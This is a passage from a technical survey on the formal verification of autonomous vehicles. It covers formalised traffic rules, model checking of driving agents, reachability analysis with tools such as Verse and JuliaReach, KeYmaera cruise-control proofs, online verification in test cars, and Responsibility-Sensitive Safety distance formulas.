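This definition is precise, but it only guarantees that the car fits. By this formula alone, a 4.5-metre car has a safe gap in 4.5 metres of empty junction with a lorry approaching at 50 mph. In later work, Alves and Schwammberger leave the required size open, because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. (Contracts that put numbers on safe distances come up in a later section.)

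A separate formula checks whether the car's intended path overlaps space that another vehicle occupies or has "claimed". A claim works like a turn signal, so a driver who turns without signalling claims no space. Schwammberger and Alves intend the check to include human road users, but they define $re$ only for autonomous vehicles, and the formula omits the symbol for other road users. Read strictly, the formula would miss a cyclist already on the junction, although the gap check might still catch the problem.

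Formalising Rule 170 requires several other choices. Schwammberger and Alves interpret "watch out" as a requirement that always applies at junctions. They turn "look all around before emerging" into three conditions: free space beyond the junction, no overlapping paths and no pedestrian ahead. They interpret "give way" as slowing down within an unspecified distance of the pedestrian. They model a pedestrian as a fixed point that is either present or absent and, when present, blocks the full width of the road. The logic therefore can't express that someone is walking towards the kerb, which is often what a driver most needs to notice.

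### When two rules conflict

Once traffic rules are written as automata, a model checker can run them side by side and search for a reachable state in which one rule requires what another forbids. Alves and Schwammberger propose doing this in Uppaal, though they had only sketched the method at the time. Their example is a red light with a green arrow, where one rule forbids a turn that the other allows. Because the green arrow is an intended exception, the example also suggests that a search would flag every such exception along with the real conflicts, and someone would have to separate the two.

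Some conflicts are hard to spot by reading the rules because they appear only partway through a manoeuvre. In the comments on *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), a blog post by the British driving standards agency DVSA, a reader asked about turning right at traffic lights. A driver waits in the yellow box at the centre of the junction, then has to wait again for a pedestrian at the side road, and may get a ticket for stopping in the box. The agency replied that individual circumstances would determine whether it was safe to give way. Although a driver can probably work with that answer, it isn't specific enough for a programmer to write as a guard.

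Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, describe a program that tells a car which rules apply and leaves the car to decide what to do. They turned the 307 rules in the Highway Code into 313 machine-readable ones, splitting some and dropping those that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility. The car sends the program its beliefs and intentions, and whether it is in an emergency. A rule applies if the car has all the beliefs and intentions that the rule lists. The program then returns actions marked "must" if they are legally binding and "should" if they are not. In seriously reduced visibility, for example, headlights are a "must" and fog lights a "should".

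When rules conflict, a "must" outranks a "should", and the car can choose between two "shoulds", but there is no such solution for two conflicting "musts". The program doesn't check for conflicts, though Collenette and colleagues think there are few enough "musts" to make checking practical. They also found an unstated ranking in the Code, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. They did not program this ranking explicitly, so a car at a red light with an officer waving it through would have to decide for itself which to follow.

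### Contradictions in the agent's own rules

An agent's own rules might conflict even if traffic law does not. In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) checked the rules of a BDI agent that drives an electric Tata Ace around a car park to find a space. The agent normally drives at 5 mph. It slows to 2 mph if something moving comes within 6 metres in front or 2 metres on any other side, and stops at 3 metres in front or 1 metre elsewhere.

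The team used MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, while designing the agent. A compiler produces the MCMAS input from the agent program. This input lists true-or-false facts (what the sensors detect, what might happen next, what the vehicle can do) and the if-then rules that connect them. For example, "car detected in the outer zone, in our path" leads to "car may collide", which leads to "slow to 2 mph".

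MCMAS checks the rules for consistency, meaning that they never make a fact both true and false:

$$AG\,\big(\neg(EX\,B_1 \wedge EX\,\neg B_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \neg(EX\,B_n \wedge EX\,\neg B_n)\big)$$

$AG$ means "in every reachable state" and $EX$ means "in some next state", so the formula excludes any state from which a fact $B_i$ could be true in one next state and false in another. MCMAS also checks for stability, meaning that the reasoning eventually settles. An agent would be unstable if one rule cancelled braking because the danger had passed and another resumed it because the braking had stopped. The check covered 1,052,670 reachable states in 0.038 seconds.

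A consistent set of rules can still be dangerous. For example, the rule "If a pedestrian is within 3 metres, drive at 5 mph" would pass both checks if no other rule contradicted it. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues therefore used a separate geometric calculation to test whether each rule keeps the vehicle far enough from other road users in the worst case.

### Where the probabilities came from

While the vehicle is driving, the agent uses PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, to judge its next move. Every 100 milliseconds it builds a model of its own planned path and one of each moving road user nearby. These models contain positions, clocks and the probability of each possible move. PRISM then computes

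$$P_{\max=?}\,[\,F\,\neg\varphi\,]$$

where $\varphi$ means that the two are at least a metre apart. The result is the highest probability that the plan ever brings them closer than that. It is a maximum because the models leave the timing of each step partly open, and PRISM assumes the worst timing.

In the published example, a pedestrian and a car approach side by side, leaving the autonomous vehicle a narrow space to pass through. The pedestrian has a 0.6 probability of keeping to the same line, 0.3 of moving behind the car and 0.1 of stopping. The car's driver has a 0.6 probability of slowing down, 0.3 of keeping going and 0.1 of stopping. PRISM calculated a maximum probability of 0.252 for a collision with the pedestrian and 0.003 for a collision with the car, taking less than 0.04 seconds for each.

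The figure of 0.252 is the chance of coming within a metre if the vehicle follows its initial plan without reacting, so it is not a failure rate. The agent can use this probability to reject the plan, and the rule about stopping at 3 metres still applies.

The behaviour data came from JAAD, a dataset of how pedestrians and drivers react to each other, and from the team's own notes on car parks. But the paper presents the numbers in its example as assumptions that may not match real behaviour, and does not show how they follow from the data.

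The results depend directly on the values in the models. The pedestrian figure, 0.252, is exactly 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, and all three values occur in the pedestrian's model. The car figure, 0.003, is exactly 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1, and these values also occur in the car's model. Each result is therefore probably the chance of one particular sequence of moves. If the three pedestrian values were each 0.1 higher, the pedestrian figure would rise from 0.252 to 0.392.

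The published collision condition may also be wrong. It counts two positions as too close only if they differ both lengthwise and sideways, so a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle would not count, however near. If the software used the same condition, the true figures could be higher.

### Exceptions, rule-breakers and vague words

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys proposals for rules that are hard to reduce to a formula. Manas and Paschke handle exceptions by adding layers to a base rule. For example, a layer on "Do not cross a solid line" permits crossing with caution to pass a stalled vehicle, and the system records which layer justified the manoeuvre. Censi and colleagues rank rules in a "rulebook", with ethical duties such as not harming pedestrians above traffic law, and customs such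 as merging in turn below it. The ranking determines which rule the car breaks when rules conflict, but someone has to justify the ranking.

Human drivers also break rules, and a car designed to assume they obey will be unprepared when they don't. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network to predict violations from how close a driver already is to breaking each formalised rule. The network improved predictions of illegal lane changes in motorway data. A predictor like this could supply better inputs for PRISM than assumed values, though its errors would affect PRISM's results.

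To define vague terms, Maierhofer and colleagues used court decisions and a German rule of thumb, by which a sufficient distance in metres is half the speed in kilometres per hour, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Others take thresholds from recorded driving. That is easier to automate, but it measures what drivers do, which may not be what the law allows. Manas and colleagues consider the tension between lawful and natural driving unresolved. They give the example of a car that might wait forever at a four-way stop because it never edges forward. The British draft principles could have the same problem, since they combine obedience to the Code with the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

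Language models may take over much of the translation. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog, a logic programming language. The model got 15 right when the prompt made it identify the parties and describe the scene before writing the code, compared with 12 when it translated directly from examples. It never correctly translated the rule that a driver in a lane too narrow for overtaking must not start to overtake.

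Newer models than GPT-4.1 would probably get more of the rules right, but Zin and colleagues also describe a problem that better translation won't solve. GPT-4.1 wrote conditions such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` with no number attached. The law doesn't give a number either, so a legislator, a court or an engineer has to choose one before a car can use the rule.

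## Proving that vehicles cannot collide

The agent programs described so far receive "the gap is safe" as a ready-made fact. Whether a gap is safe depends on how fast each vehicle is moving, how hard it can brake and what it does next. Reachability analysis can determine this by projecting a whole set of positions and speeds forward in time at once.

### Moving a set forward

Take a car that starts somewhere in the first metre of a lane and travels at a steady speed of between 10 and 11 m/s. One second later it is between 10 and 12 metres along the lane, and after two seconds between 20 and 23. Two short sums have covered every starting position and every speed in the range. A full analysis does the same for all the vehicles in a scene:

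1. Take the set of all positions, speeds and headings that the vehicles might start with, and note which mode each vehicle is in.
2. Move the set forward by a short time step, using the equations of motion for those modes.
3. Check whether the result overlaps the unsafe set, such as all states in which two vehicles are less than a metre apart.
4. Check whether any vehicle could now change mode. If one could, start a new branch in which it has.
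5. Repeat from step 2 in every branch until the time limit.

If no branch touches the unsafe set, no run of the model contains a collision within the time limit. A 20-second analysis does not rule out a collision after 20 seconds.

### A two-lane highway

Li and colleagues explain their tool, Verse, with an example of two cars on a straight, two-lane road. The lanes are 100 metres long, and their centre lines are 4 metres apart. The ego car starts within the first 0.1 metres of the right-hand lane, up to 0.8 metres to either side of the lane's centre line. The other car is ahead of it.

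The ego car's decisions are a short Python program with three modes: cruise, switch left and switch right. While cruising, the car starts to switch left if the other car is in the same lane and

$$6 < x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{ego}} < 8,$$

where $x$ is the distance along the road in metres. Once it has moved 2.5 metres sideways, it goes back to cruising, now in the left lane.

The map is a separate module, so an engineer can run the same driving program on a different road without rewriting it. When the program issues a command to switch left, the map supplies a path for the car to steer along, such as a diagonal from 10 metres along the right lane to 14 metres along the left one.

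A sensor module stands between the cars and returns a set of possible readings, which is a single reading if the sensor is perfect.

From these parts Verse builds an execution tree. Each node holds a set $S$ of positions, speeds and headings, and a list $d$ of the modes that the cars are in. The step from one node to the next is

$$S' = \text{post}_{d,d'}\big(\text{post}_{d,\delta}(S)\big).$$

The inner function moves the set forward by a time $\delta$, and the outer one applies a change of modes from $d$ to $d'$. In the example, both cars cruise at the root of the tree. When the range of possible gaps first overlaps the 6-to-8-metre window, Verse adds a node in which the ego car is switching left, and later adds another in which it cruises in the left lane. Only one car changes mode at each step. If two cars could change at the same instant, the tree includes both orders.

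Verse uses other software for the inner function, which is the difficult one. In most of the experiments this is DryVR, which simulates sample runs, fits a bound on how far apart nearby runs can drift, and widens the sample runs by that bound. If the fitted bound were too small for some run that DryVR never simulated, the resulting set would miss that run. The result is therefore weaker than a proof derived from the equations of motion, even though the rest of the method is exhaustive.

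Because Verse generates only the mode combinations it reaches, it can handle more than two cars. Analysing three cars on three straight lanes took 6 seconds on a laptop and involved 5 discrete states. Analysing seven cars on five lanes took 90 seconds and involved 37 states.

### Curved lanes and half a metre of noise

In the three-car scene, one car changes lane to avoid the others, which hold their speed and never react. On straight lanes, Verse proved that no two cars come within a metre of each other. Li and colleagues then changed one line of the set-up to make the lanes curved, and the proof failed because the analysis found a possible violation after the reacting car merges left.

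They don't say what went wrong. One plausible cause is that the highway program measures the gap along a fixed axis, which works on a straight road but not on a bend. Whatever the cause, a proof for one road shape doesn't apply to another, so someone has to repeat the analysis for each.

Sensor noise affects when a car may change mode. Suppose the highway car above misjudges the other car's position by up to 0.5 metres. At a true gap of 5.6 metres it might read 6.1 and start to switch, so the window for switching grows from 6–8 metres to 5.5–8.5. Li and colleagues added noise of this size to the three-car scene. On straight lanes the number of discrete states stayed at 5, but the lane change could begin over a longer stretch of road, which widened the set of places the car might reach. On curved lanes, the safety check failed in the first state instead of the fourth.

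That last analysis took only 3.5 seconds, compared with 9.2 seconds without noise, because Verse stops at the first failure. A short running time can therefore mean a worse result, and Li and colleagues warn against interpreting running times without also considering the verdicts.

Loose sets also create extra branches. On a road network imported from a standard map format, the three-car analysis had 7 discrete states with DryVR and 49 with NeuReach, an alternative that trains a neural network for each mode. NeuReach's wider sets satisfied conditions for changing mode that DryVR's tighter sets did not. The running time was 41 seconds with DryVR and 33 minutes with NeuReach.

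### Why the guarantee shrinks along a line of vehicles

The line of braking vehicles from the first section gives the clearest measure of looseness. Each vehicle behind the leader brakes at 2 m/s² once some vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. The safety property is that no vehicle comes within a metre of the one in front. Li and colleagues ran the scene in Verse and in JuliaReach, an established reachability tool, and recorded the smallest separation each tool could guarantee. The true smallest separation, calculated directly, is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres.

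| Vehicles | Verse: time | JuliaReach: time | Verse: guaranteed separation | JuliaReach: guaranteed separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.84 s | 77.5 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 6.22 s | 242.6 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 21.50 s | 446.8 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Both tools proved every case safe. Verse was 42, 39 and 21 times faster, but its guarantee lost about 3.4 metres with each added vehicle, while JuliaReach's barely moved. (A valid guarantee cannot exceed the true minimum, so the 11.5 metres presumably belongs to a different pair of vehicles or a different case from those where JuliaReach guaranteed 11.9.)

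The loss occurs because Verse stores a separate range for each quantity, which makes every set a box. Suppose one vehicle is always exactly 15 metres behind another, and the front one is between 100 and 102 metres along the road. The rear one is then between 85 and 87 metres along. From those two ranges alone, the gap could be anything from 13 to 17 metres, because the box doesn't record how the two positions are related.

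In a line of vehicles, this error grows from each vehicle to the next. The second vehicle brakes when it gets within 18 metres of the first, so a range of positions for the first produces a range of braking times for the second. This spreads out the second vehicle's later positions, which in turn spread out the third's braking times. In any actual run, a vehicle that brakes early makes the one behind it brake early too, and the gap hardly changes. The boxes lose this connection, so the analysis has to allow for the front vehicle stopping as early as possible while the rear one brakes as late as possible. JuliaReach uses shapes that preserve such connections, which is a large part of why it is slower.

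If the loss continued at the same rate, a fifth vehicle would reduce Verse's guarantee to about 0.8 metres. The proof would then fail because it requires at least 1 metre, even though the vehicles would still stop more than 11 metres apart. A failed proof of this kind means only that the set was too loose to rule out a collision.

When an attempt is inconclusive, engineers can try again with tighter sets. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) describes an algorithm that does this automatically by reducing the permitted error after each inconclusive attempt. In a traffic scene with six other vehicles, it needed two refinements and 64 seconds to prove that a planned path was safe. The algorithm also computes an inner approximation, which contains only states that the model can reach. If any of these states is unsafe,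 the path is unsafe, at least in the model.

Verse's guarantee is further weakened because its model treats each vehicle as a point, which the table does not show. If the points are the centres of cars 4.5 metres long, a true separation of 11.5 metres leaves 7 metres between bumpers, but a guaranteed separation of 4.26 metres does not rule out contact.

### What Verse leaves out

The first of three limits that Li and colleagues acknowledge concerns sensing. A fixed error of half a metre describes a simple rangefinder fairly well, but the errors of a camera system based on machine learning depend on the scene, the light and the weather. Such a system may also miss a cyclist altogether.

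Verse's second limitation is that the sets it computes can be loose. The worst result came from a standard gearbox test with frequent impacts, where the final set was about 1,915 times as wide as the starting one, compared with 2.2 times for JuliaReach. Verse redraws its box at every change of mode, and each redrawing adds error, so the result depends heavily on how the model is written. Li and colleagues modelled the same controller, which updates 100 times a second, in two ways. Over one second, the set grew by a factor of 1.21 when the updates were inside the equations of motion, and by a factor of 105 when each update was a separate change of mode. They are working on a replacement for the boxes, and in early trials it made some sets up to 50% narrower.

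The third limit, noted in the first section, is that vehicles affect one another only through mode changes. The tool therefore cannot model a convoy vehicle that constantly adjusts its speed to stay 5 metres behind the one ahead, as vehicles in the message-based platoon do. This is a serious gap for a multi-agent tool, since following the car in front is most of what drivers do on a motorway.

### A proof for any number of cars

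In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) had already addressed car-following with KeYmaera, a theorem prover that works with symbols instead of numerical sets. Their guarantee covers any number of cars in any number of lanes and doesn't weaken as cars join.

The proof rests on one relation between a following car $f$ and the car ahead, $\ell$. Let $x$ be a car's position and $v$ its speed. All cars can brake at a rate of at least $b$, and none can brake harder than $B$. The follower is safely behind if both cars are moving forwards, the follower is behind the leader, and

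$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} < x_\ell + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B}.$$

The left side is where the follower would stop with the weakest brakes allowed, and the right side is where the leader would stop with the strongest.

The follower also needs time to notice that the leader is braking. If it receives an update at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds and can accelerate at up to $A$, it may choose its own speed only when

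$$x_\ell - x_f > \frac{v_f^2}{2b} - \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B} + \left(1 + \frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\varepsilon v_f + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

Otherwise the follower has to brake, or stay where it is if it has already stopped. The last term covers the worst case, in which the follower accelerates as hard as it can until the next update. It travels $\varepsilon v_f + \frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2$ in that time, and the speed it gains lengthens its stopping distance by $A/b$ times that distance.

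For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $A = 2$, $b = 6$ and $B = 8$ m/s², and an update every half second. The follower needs a gap of 39 metres, plus the length of a car because this model also treats cars as points. If every car braked at exactly 6 m/s², 20 metres would be enough, so almost half the gap allows for the car in front having better brakes.

The formula also implies that in a convoy with 5-metre gaps, at the same speed and with identical brakes of 6 m/s², each vehicle would have to respond to the one ahead within about 0.12 seconds.

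Loos and colleagues first proved that two cars which start safely apart and follow these rules always stay safely apart. KeYmaera's notation for this is

$$(f \ll \ell) \rightarrow [\text{llc}]\,(f \ll \ell),$$

where $f \ll \ell$ means that $f$ is safely behind $\ell$, and $[\text{llc}]$ means "after every possible run of the two-car control program".

The result also extends to a lane of cars. Reaction delays can cause a pile-up when each driver brakes a little later than the one in front. Here the delays don't accumulate, because every car keeps enough distance to stop no matter what the car ahead does.

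Lane changes bring another danger, because two cars may try to merge at once, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it. The first needs the third car to slow down, and the second needs it to speed up. The proof avoids this conflict by requiring a safe gap in front of and behind a car before it enters a lane, so no other car has to make room. During the change, the car counts as being in both lanes.

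The details of braking and acceleration appear only in the two-car proof, so an engineer who changes the controller only has to redo that proof. The KeYmaera proof also covers all values of $A$, $b$, $B$ and $\varepsilon$, whereas Verse would need a new run for each set of values. But someone has to find the right relation between the cars first, which Loos and colleagues did by hand.

The proof makes strict assumptions. It assumes that the road is straight and that every car follows the same rule. It also assumes that each car can identify the car directly ahead and gets accurate information about it within $\varepsilon$ seconds, and that acceleration takes effect as soon as a controller sets it. Loos and colleagues left sensor error, curved lanes and unsynchronised updates to future work.

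The choice of $\varepsilon$ also affects how well traffic flows. Loos, Witmer and colleagues point out in *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers* that a car that allows more time for a wireless update is more likely to receive one, but can't safely accelerate as hard in the meantime. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) extends this line of work to learned controllers.

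### From the proof to the agent's program

The cruise control proof is about rules, and a car runs a program. Dennis and colleagues wrote a BDI agent that tries to drive at the speed limit, keeps to the left-hand lane as British drivers should, and overtakes on the right. They wanted to show that these extra goals never lead it to break the rules in the proof. Using the program model checker AJPF, they confirmed that

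$$\Box\,(\mathbf{D}\,\text{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{safe}),$$

which means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. They proved matching properties for changing lane to the left and to the right.

Dividing the verification between two tools is sensible. KeYmaera shows that any controller that follows the rules is safe, and AJPF shows that this agent follows them. There are still gaps between the two results, though.

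The rules require a car to brake when it doesn't have a safe gap, and it isn't enough to avoid accelerating. The agent has a plan for braking when the gap stops being safe, but the property above doesn't cover it, so an agent that held its speed as it closed in on a lorry would still satisfy the property. The proof also requires the car to react within $\varepsilon$ seconds, and AJPF has no clocks, so it can't show that the agent decides in time.

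Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that "safe" is calculated correctly. In their simulation, the surrounding software calculates it with the formula from the cruise control proof, but the formula printed in their paper omits the term $\varepsilon v_f$. In the 30 m/s example, this omission would shorten the required gap from 39 metres to 19. The error may be only in the printed text. If it was also in the software, AJPF could not have detected it, because the agent would still have accelerated only when it believed it was safe.

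### Checking while the car drives

The methods above run before the car sets out, on a chosen road and starting arrangement, whereas online verification runs in the car several times a second, on the traffic around it. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated it with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, later built a faster version and installed it in a BMW 7-series.

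In their design, an ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do. A second program computes everywhere those road users could legally go. It then finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still avoid a collision, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from there, braking or swerving into another lane. The car may follow the proposed path only if such a manoeuvre exists.

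The argument that this keeps the car safe is a proof by induction. The car starts parked and can stay parked. Once it is moving, it always has a checked plan that ends in a safe state. If the next check succeeds, the car switches to the new plan, and if it fails, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has. The safe state must be one in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or following another vehicle at a safe distance.

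This final state matters because the prediction is useful only over a short time. Ignoring speed limits, a car that can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road after one second and a 20-metre stretch after two. Within several seconds, the possible positions fill most of the nearby road, so almost any plan looks unsafe. Pek and Althoff used emergency manoeuvres of 5 seconds. At their braking limit of 4 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h stops in about three and a half seconds. From 100 km/h it would need about seven, so the manoeuvre would have to end at a safe following distance rather than at a standstill.

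The researchers made 127 test drives. In some, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side while a foam car stood in the lane. The verification program let the car continue for 7 seconds, then took over and stopped it just short of the foam car. In others, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that had cut in, and around a foam pedestrian whose movements were simulated. The car avoided a collision every time. The tests are convincing evidence that a real car can drive these manoeuvres, although the traffic around it was very simple.

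### The price of caution

To see how often the system would interfere in real traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route into Munich and ran the checks afterwards. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

They judged 47 of these failures to be justified. In 26 the driver was too close to the vehicle in front, in 3 a pedestrian had stepped into the road, and in 18 the sensor information about the scene was too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms. Of these, 33 arose because the program didn't account for the right-of-way rules and predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the ego car's path. A numerical fault caused 14, and a vehicle that drove off the edge of the map into a parking area caused 7.

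Over an average journey of 23 minutes, the false alarms add up to roughly 12 seconds of driving. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%, which Pek and Althoff think passengers would hardly notice. A driver close behind might notice it, though. The 18 cases of uncertainty could also count as false alarms, since people usually use the term for braking for something that isn't there. Including them would raise the total to 72 out of 101. Because a human was driving, the study can't show how the traffic would have responded to the interventions.

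Gentler emergency manoeuvres make the car more cautious overall. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentle braking takes longer, so the prediction has to reach further ahead, the range of possible positions of other vehicles grows, and the car rejects more of its own plans. The trade-off is between occasional harsh manoeuvres and constantly timid driving. Limited computing power also makes the car more cautious. Gruber and Althoff's method in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* first produces a quick, overcautious answer from a coarse model, then improves it if there is time before the car must act.

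Hidden road users are the hardest case. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites a February 2024 crash in San Francisco in which a driverless Waymo car hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck. A car could guard against this by assuming a cyclist is behind every truck, but it would then have to pass every truck very slowly.

One method keeps track of where a hidden road user could be and rules out places as the car moves forward and sees that they are empty. The planner also accounts for what the car will be able to see later. It can plan to continue if the road turns out to be clear and to brake if someone appears, after checking that there will be time to brake. At a simulated junction, this approach was less cautious than planning for the worst case throughout, and it kept the safety guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the car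 correctly detects everything in its line of sight.

Online verification can also supervise planners that nobody knows how to verify directly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems that use machine learning for every step from sensor data to planned path, finds that formal verification of these systems lags far behind benchmark testing, and expects them to need online verification. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model suggests driving decisions and a reachability analysis removes those that could lead to a collision. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues paired their checker with a planner that did not account for other traffic, and the car still carried out only safe manoeuvres.

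Pek, Manzinger and colleagues guarantee what they call "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The guarantee is also limited to the movements covered by the prediction. In the BMW tests, the prediction capped pedestrian speed at 2 m/s, a brisk walk, so the guarantee would not cover a child running into the road.

The other driver in the Cruise crash of June 2022, who was speeding and went straight on from a lane for buses and right turns, would probably also have fallen outside Pek and Althoff's prediction. The prediction can widen once a vehicle has visibly broken a rule, which might have accounted for the speeding. The illegal path through the junction would have been harder to allow for, because the driver was not yet on it when the robotaxi had to decide.

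## Vehicles approved separately and what happens when they meet

The proofs in the previous section all require some knowledge of the other vehicles. Loos and colleagues assumed that every car follows the same control rule, and the Verse tool needs a program for each vehicle in the scene. Nobody has that information for real traffic. In October 2026, 26 companies held permits to test automated vehicles in California, and they keep their designs secret and change them after sale. A single over-the-air update can alter two million cars overnight, as Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*. (This is Yueshan Li of ETH Zurich, not the Li who led the work on Verse.) US regulators have no right to approve designs in advance, so they can't model all the cars together either.

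When vehicles are approved separately, each maker has to show that its car is safe among cars it has never seen, some of which don't exist yet. One approach is for every maker to build to the same contract, and another is for every maker to test against a published reference vehicle.

### A contract for following another car

The best-known contract is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by miles driven. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If the public expects machines to be a thousand times safer, demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

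Like the "legal safety" of Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, RSS is meant only to keep the car from causing accidents, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. The Mobileye team based this aim on the "duty of care" in tort law, the principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They reduced it to five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

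Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains RSS as a contract in which each vehicle must follow the rules and may assume that the others do too. For each driving situation, RSS pairs a condition that the car can check immediately with a "proper response", a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition holds. Nobody needs to know how the other car makes its decisions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS to supervise a driving system that is too complex to verify. A simple backup controller carries out the proper response when the condition fails, and the main system takes over again once the condition holds with a margin.

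The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. RSS requires the same gap here as the cruise control proof of Loos and colleagues, but measured from bumper to bumper. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$, accelerates at up to $a_{\max}$ during a response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The gap has to cover the distance that the rear car travels while responding (the first two terms below) and while braking (the third), minus the front car's braking distance (the fourth):

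$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s² during it. The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The formula gives

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ metres}.$$

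That distance takes about two seconds to drive, which matches the two-second rule for human drivers. With a gap of 35 metres, the rear car would hit the stopped car at about 24 km/h. Most of the distance is needed because the rear car brakes gently, at a rate Hasuo describes as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², about 13 metres would be enough.

What RSS adds to the cruise control proof is the idea of responsibility, along with rules for many more situations.

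Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this from one emergency to a whole journey with an induction like Pek and Althoff's. Whenever the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the car begins its proper response, which ends either at a safe distance or in a stop without a collision.

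The same argument works in traffic because the car can deal with each neighbour separately. Each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car keeps to the lowest limit. This depends on choosing the rules carefully. If the contract also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car might have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

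At junctions, RSS gives priority to the road with the green light, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. RSS also requires a safe distance from pedestrians. For example, someone standing on a residential street who takes half a second to react and can speed up and slow down at 2 m/s² could move half a metre before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

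### What the guarantee assumes

If every road user follows RSS, there are no collisions. If only one car follows it, that car will never run into the one ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't roll backwards or brake harder than the assumed maximum, $b_{\max}$. Hasuo's example of an event outside these assumptions is a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly.

The guarantee is about responsibility, which can differ from what people expect of a "provably safe" car. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car may hit the pedestrian and not be responsible under RSS.

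The value of $b_{\max}$ is the hardest to choose, because the rear car can't detect what brakes the front car has. A higher value makes the assumption true more often but lengthens every gap. With no limit at all, the car would have to treat each vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Germany has set this one and lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would make the gap 45.4 metres. A car that kept only 40.4 metres, assuming 8 m/s², would be 5 metres too close if the car in front braked at 10 m/s².

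### Objections to RSS

Much of the early criticism came from people working with the companies behind RSS. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined RSS in a project funded by Intel, which then owned Mobileye and employed Weast. The main complaint is that braking depends on the slope and surface of the road as well as the car's tyres and brake temperature. A car in a tight bend also needs some of its grip for turning, which leaves less for braking. Conditions can differ even between two cars on the same road, as when the front car brakes on a cleared tyre track while the one behind slides on ice just beside it.

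The calculated RSS distance at 25 m/s varies widely with brakes and road surface. With fairly good braking for both cars, it is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front one isn't, it is 727 metres. A car that always kept a 727-metre gap would be impractical on dry roads.

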